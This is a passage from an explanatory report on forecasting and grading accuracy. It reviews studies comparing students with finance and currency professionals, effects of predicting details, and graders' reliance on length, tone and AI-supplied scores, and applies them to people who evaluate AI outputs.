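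Yates and his co-authors recruited 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students from finance classes at the University of Michigan. The typical undergraduate had taken three finance classes, and the typical graduate student had taken five. Ten of the graduate students and three of the undergraduates had some work experience in finance.

The students made forecasts for 31 companies for the first quarter of 1986. For each company, they gave the probability that the change in its share price would fall in each of six ranges, such as a rise of 5% to 10%, and did the same for its earnings. They had ten days and a folder of past prices and earnings, and they could consult anyone except each other.

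The score adds up the squared errors for all six ranges, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Someone who gives each range a probability of one sixth always scores (5/6)² + 5 × (1/6)², or 0.833.

| Forecaster | Score on share prices | Score on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates (median) | 1.1538 | 1.1000 |
| Graduate students (median) | 1.1968 | 1.2471 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.833 | 0.833 |
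| Past frequency of each range | 0.7283 | 0.7826 |

The undergraduates did better than the graduate students on both tasks, but assigning equal probabilities would have beaten both groups by a much larger margin. Slopes were close to zero in both groups, so neither could tell which companies would do well. The groups were about equally well calibrated but differed in scatter, which on earnings was 0.149 for the undergraduates and 0.230 for the graduate students. Scatter on share prices also rose with the number of finance classes a student had taken.

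Yates and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the graduate students responded to cues they wrongly thought were predictive. The undergraduates knew they knew little, so their forecasts varied less from company to company. The researchers can't rule out that the graduate students found good cues and used them badly. At least a little predictive information was available, since professional analysts' average earnings forecasts, which the students could have looked up, had a correlation of 0.22 with actual earnings.

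Boldness could also explain the scatter. In the chatbot example, the patient's hunches had a scatter of 0.01 when the patient stated them as 60% and 40%, but would have a scatter of 0.24 if stated as 100% and 0%. The graduate students spread their probabilities less evenly across the six ranges than the undergraduates did, so they may have used the same poor cues but trusted them more.

The study was also small and covered a single, unusual quarter, in which about 61% of the shares rose by more than 10%, compared with 28% in the past data. None of the participants was a practising professional, so the study is better evidence about people who have learned some finance than about experts.

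### Currency professionals who beat students

Psychologists use the term "process-performance paradox" for cases where people know a lot about a subject but still predict it poorly. Önkal, Yates and colleagues (2003), in *Professional vs. amateur judgment accuracy*, looked for the paradox in exchange-rate forecasts and mostly didn't find it.

The study compared 40 professionals, who were currency dealers or made currency forecasts for their companies, with 57 business students in Ankara. The students were well-informed amateurs. They generally had training in finance, and Turks at the time often changed their pay into whichever currency they expected to do best. Everyone forecast ten exchange rates, five against the Turkish lira, both a day and a week ahead. They predicted the rate, gave a range they were 90% sure would contain it, and said whether it would rise and how sure they were. The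 table shows each group's median.

| Measure | Professionals, day ahead | Students, day ahead | Professionals, week ahead | Students, week ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted rate | 0.30% | 0.40% | 0.90% | 1.00% |
| Share of directions right | 73% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Brier score for direction | 0.195 | 0.225 | 0.176 | 0.185 |
| Slope | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.195 | 0.128 |
| Scatter | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.032 |

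The professionals were more accurate because their forecasts varied more with the actual outcomes. For forecasts made a day ahead, their slope, which measures this, was three times the students', while scatter was almost the same in both groups. Önkal and colleagues infer that the professionals relied heavily on predictive information. They suggest that a small number of closely linked exchange rates may be easier to learn about than thousands of companies, each with its own problems. Currency dealers also find out quickly whether they were right.

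A single cue, the steady fall of the lira, may account for much of this. High inflation was weakening the lira in those years, and half of the rates were against it. A forecaster who knew the overall share of increases, and gave that share as the probability every time, would have scored 0.182 a day ahead. That implies that about 76% of the daily changes were increases, so someone who always said "increase" would have been right slightly more often than the typical professional. Both groups knew the lira was falling, and the professionals may mostly have been readier than the students to act on it.

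The groups also overlapped a lot. On day-ahead predictions, the best student had a Brier score of 0.155, better than the typical professional's 0.195. On week-ahead predictions of the rate, the least accurate professional did worse than the least accurate student.

In the two studies, relying heavily on information went with lower accuracy only where the cues were poor. This doesn't prove that the quality of the cues made the difference, because the studies also compared different kinds of people. Students halfway through a business degree may misuse cues that a dealer with years of feedback has learned to ignore. Still, the studies are evidence against the idea that knowing more usually makes people forecast worse. The social scientists who forecast changes in American society also did better when they used past data than when they relied on theory or intuition.

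Forecasters of AI evaluations have used poor cues too, such as the belief that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench.

### How sure the forecasters were

Önkal and colleagues also found that the same people could look overconfident or underconfident depending on the question. Forecasters stated how sure they were of each predicted direction. For forecasts a day ahead, the students' average confidence was 5 percentage points higher than the share they got right, while the professionals' was 2 points lower. For forecasts a week ahead, both groups were overconfident by 3 or 4 points.

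Before starting, everyone had also estimated how many directions they would get right overall, and these estimates were too low. The typical professional expected to get half of the week-ahead directions right but got 74% right. Önkal and colleagues suggest that people forecasting a particular rate fail to think of reasons they might be wrong, whereas people estimating their overall success remember how they did in the past.

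The professionals were no better than the students at setting ranges. Day-ahead ranges that should have contained the rate 90% of the time did so 54% of the time for professionals and 56% for students. For week-ahead ranges, the figures were 44% and 40%. Both groups were much too sure of each range, though they had largely foreseen how often the ranges would miss. When asked beforehand, the typical member of each group expected only 60% of the day-ahead ranges to contain the rate.

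An expert's advantage over lay people can disappear when the forecast takes a different form. For example, a machine learning researcher who is good at predicting whether a benchmark score will pass 80% may be no better than a lay person at predicting the range it will fall in.

### Predicting details first

Thinking about more information can also lead people to rely less on their best cue. Kelly (2015), in *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse*, tested this in 19 experiments, in which 10,895 people on Mechanical Turk predicted the results of 724 professional sports games. She was following up smaller experiments, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better*, in which people predicted the winners of football matches less accurately if they had to predict the exact score.

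Some participants only picked the winner of each game. Others also predicted a detail, such as the final score or the number of saves by each goalkeeper. Kelly counted a pick as wise if the betting odds favoured that team. Each row of the table compares the two groups on the same games, but the games differ from row to row.

| Detail predicted | Favourites picked, winner only | Favourites picked, with the detail |
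|---|---|---|
| Final score | 65.5% | 63.0% |
| Other relevant details, such as hits, free throws or saves | 64.9% | 63.1% |
| Irrelevant details, such as the temperature outside an indoor arena | 71.2% | 71.0% |

Predicting the irrelevant details took just as much effort but made no significant difference, so tiredness doesn't explain the effect. Thinking too hard doesn't explain it either. People reported thinking harder about games with larger bonuses, yet their picks for those games were no worse.

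Kelly then measured how much weight people gave to two useful cues. When people only picked the winners of evenly matched games, they were 17 percentage points more likely to choose a team if it had the better record and 14 points more likely if it was playing at home. People who predicted scores gave less weight to both cues. Those who predicted other relevant details also gave less weight to both, but only the drop for home advantage was statistically significant.

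Kelly's explanation is that predicting saves makes people think about the goalkeepers, and they keep thinking about them when picking a winner. This is a guess, because she didn't observe what people were thinking. A good goalkeeper has already helped the team win games, so the team's record includes most of that information. Her explanation does fit an older experiment she describes, in which people who predicted basketball winners from the teams' records and half-time scores did worse if they also knew the teams' names. A famous name seems relevant but adds almost nothing to the record and the score. Few people would make the same mistake with obviously irrelevant information, such as the weather outside an indoor arena.

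The effect is reliable but small. Favourites won only 57.7% of the games, so picking them 2.5 percentage points less often would lower accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, or one extra mistake in 260 games. Still, a tester who wants a forecast of a benchmark score could avoid the effect without extra work by asking for the score first and for details about the model afterwards.

### Length, fluency and tone

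Graders also use cues. The dose is the best cue to whether the headache answer is accurate, but only a grader who knows the right dose can use it. Anyone can see that the answer is long, fluent and confident.

Those features may help raters grade answers from a mix of models, since a model that writes clumsily probably makes more factual mistakes too. They are much less useful for finding the errors of a single fluent model. Shekar and colleagues' lay raters found GPT-3's low-accuracy answers almost as easy to understand as its high-accuracy ones, so ease of reading could hardly have helped them tell the two apart. A confident tone can mislead raters if the model sounds as sure of an invented dose as of a correct one.

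LLM judges can rely on these cues too. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports a test in which three leading AI systems graded more than 750 psychology essays from three British universities. The AI systems rewarded length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity more than the human examiners did. This suggests experienced examiners can look past such features, but the test had no lay graders, so it doesn't establish that the examiners' subject knowledge was the reason. The law professors in Salinas and colleagues' study, however, chose longer answers more often, though some of those answers may have been better because they covered more.

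A tester can check whether graders reward length by showing some of them the original headache answer and others the same answer with two harmless paragraphs added. If the longer version gets higher accuracy grades, length is affecting the grades. Changing the dose instead of the length would show whether graders notice the cue that matters for accuracy.

### When graders see an AI's score

Testers increasingly have an AI grade an output first and a person check the grade. The AI's score gives that person another cue, whose value depends on how often the AI is right. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how 1,339 Greek schoolteachers reacted to a score that was clearly wrong.

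Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a relevant subject, with a grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly labelled the grade as coming from a colleague or from an AI system. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The 5 was too harsh for some teachers' student, who had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others', who had only one and deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grades, and the researchers measured how many points each was from the correct grade. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by 3 points.

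| Wrong grade | Average distance, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Even with the answers marked for them, the teachers removed on average only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one. They corrected the harsh grade less when it was labeled as coming from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, based on a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location. The simple averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Random assignment should have made the groups similar already, so it is a little worrying that the adjustment changes the result this much.

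For lenient grades, the AI label made no significant difference. But that estimate is much less precise, with an interval from 0.63 points closer to the right grade to 0.41 points further away, so the study could have missed an effect of 0.3 points in either direction.

The paper's explanation is that teachers took harshness as a sign of a competent AI. The evidence for this is weak because teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own grade, so they may have been justifying that grade. The paper is also inconsistent, since it links the AI label to higher perceived ability in the harsh case but reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that teachers deferred to the AI's harsh grades despite considering it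 less competent and less fair.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between subgroups were uncertain. The study doesn't establish that expertise makes people defer to AI, because it had no lay group and its checklist let anyone who could count correct answers work out the grade. It does show that a wrong score can influence professionals even when they have everything they need to work out the right one. Teachers rarely have such complete information in real grading, and Goulas and colleagues note that the added uncertainty could increase or reduce teachers' reliance on the AI.

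A little evidence suggests that lay people would do no better. According to Digital Health Insights, doctors judged a treatment by an AI's wrong classification of patients even when the patients' results contradicted that classification. This closely matched the researchers' earlier results with lay people, although the two groups were studied separately.

Professionals can also fail to benefit from useful AI predictions. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists became more accurate when given contextual information the AI lacked, but not, on average, when given the AI's predictions. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist's judgement and an AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on a scan,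 their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were based on different information.

A tester can avoid part of this problem by having graders record their own grade before they see the AI's, so that the AI's grade can't influence it. The tester can then use outputs with known faults to work out how much weight to give the person's grade and the AI's.
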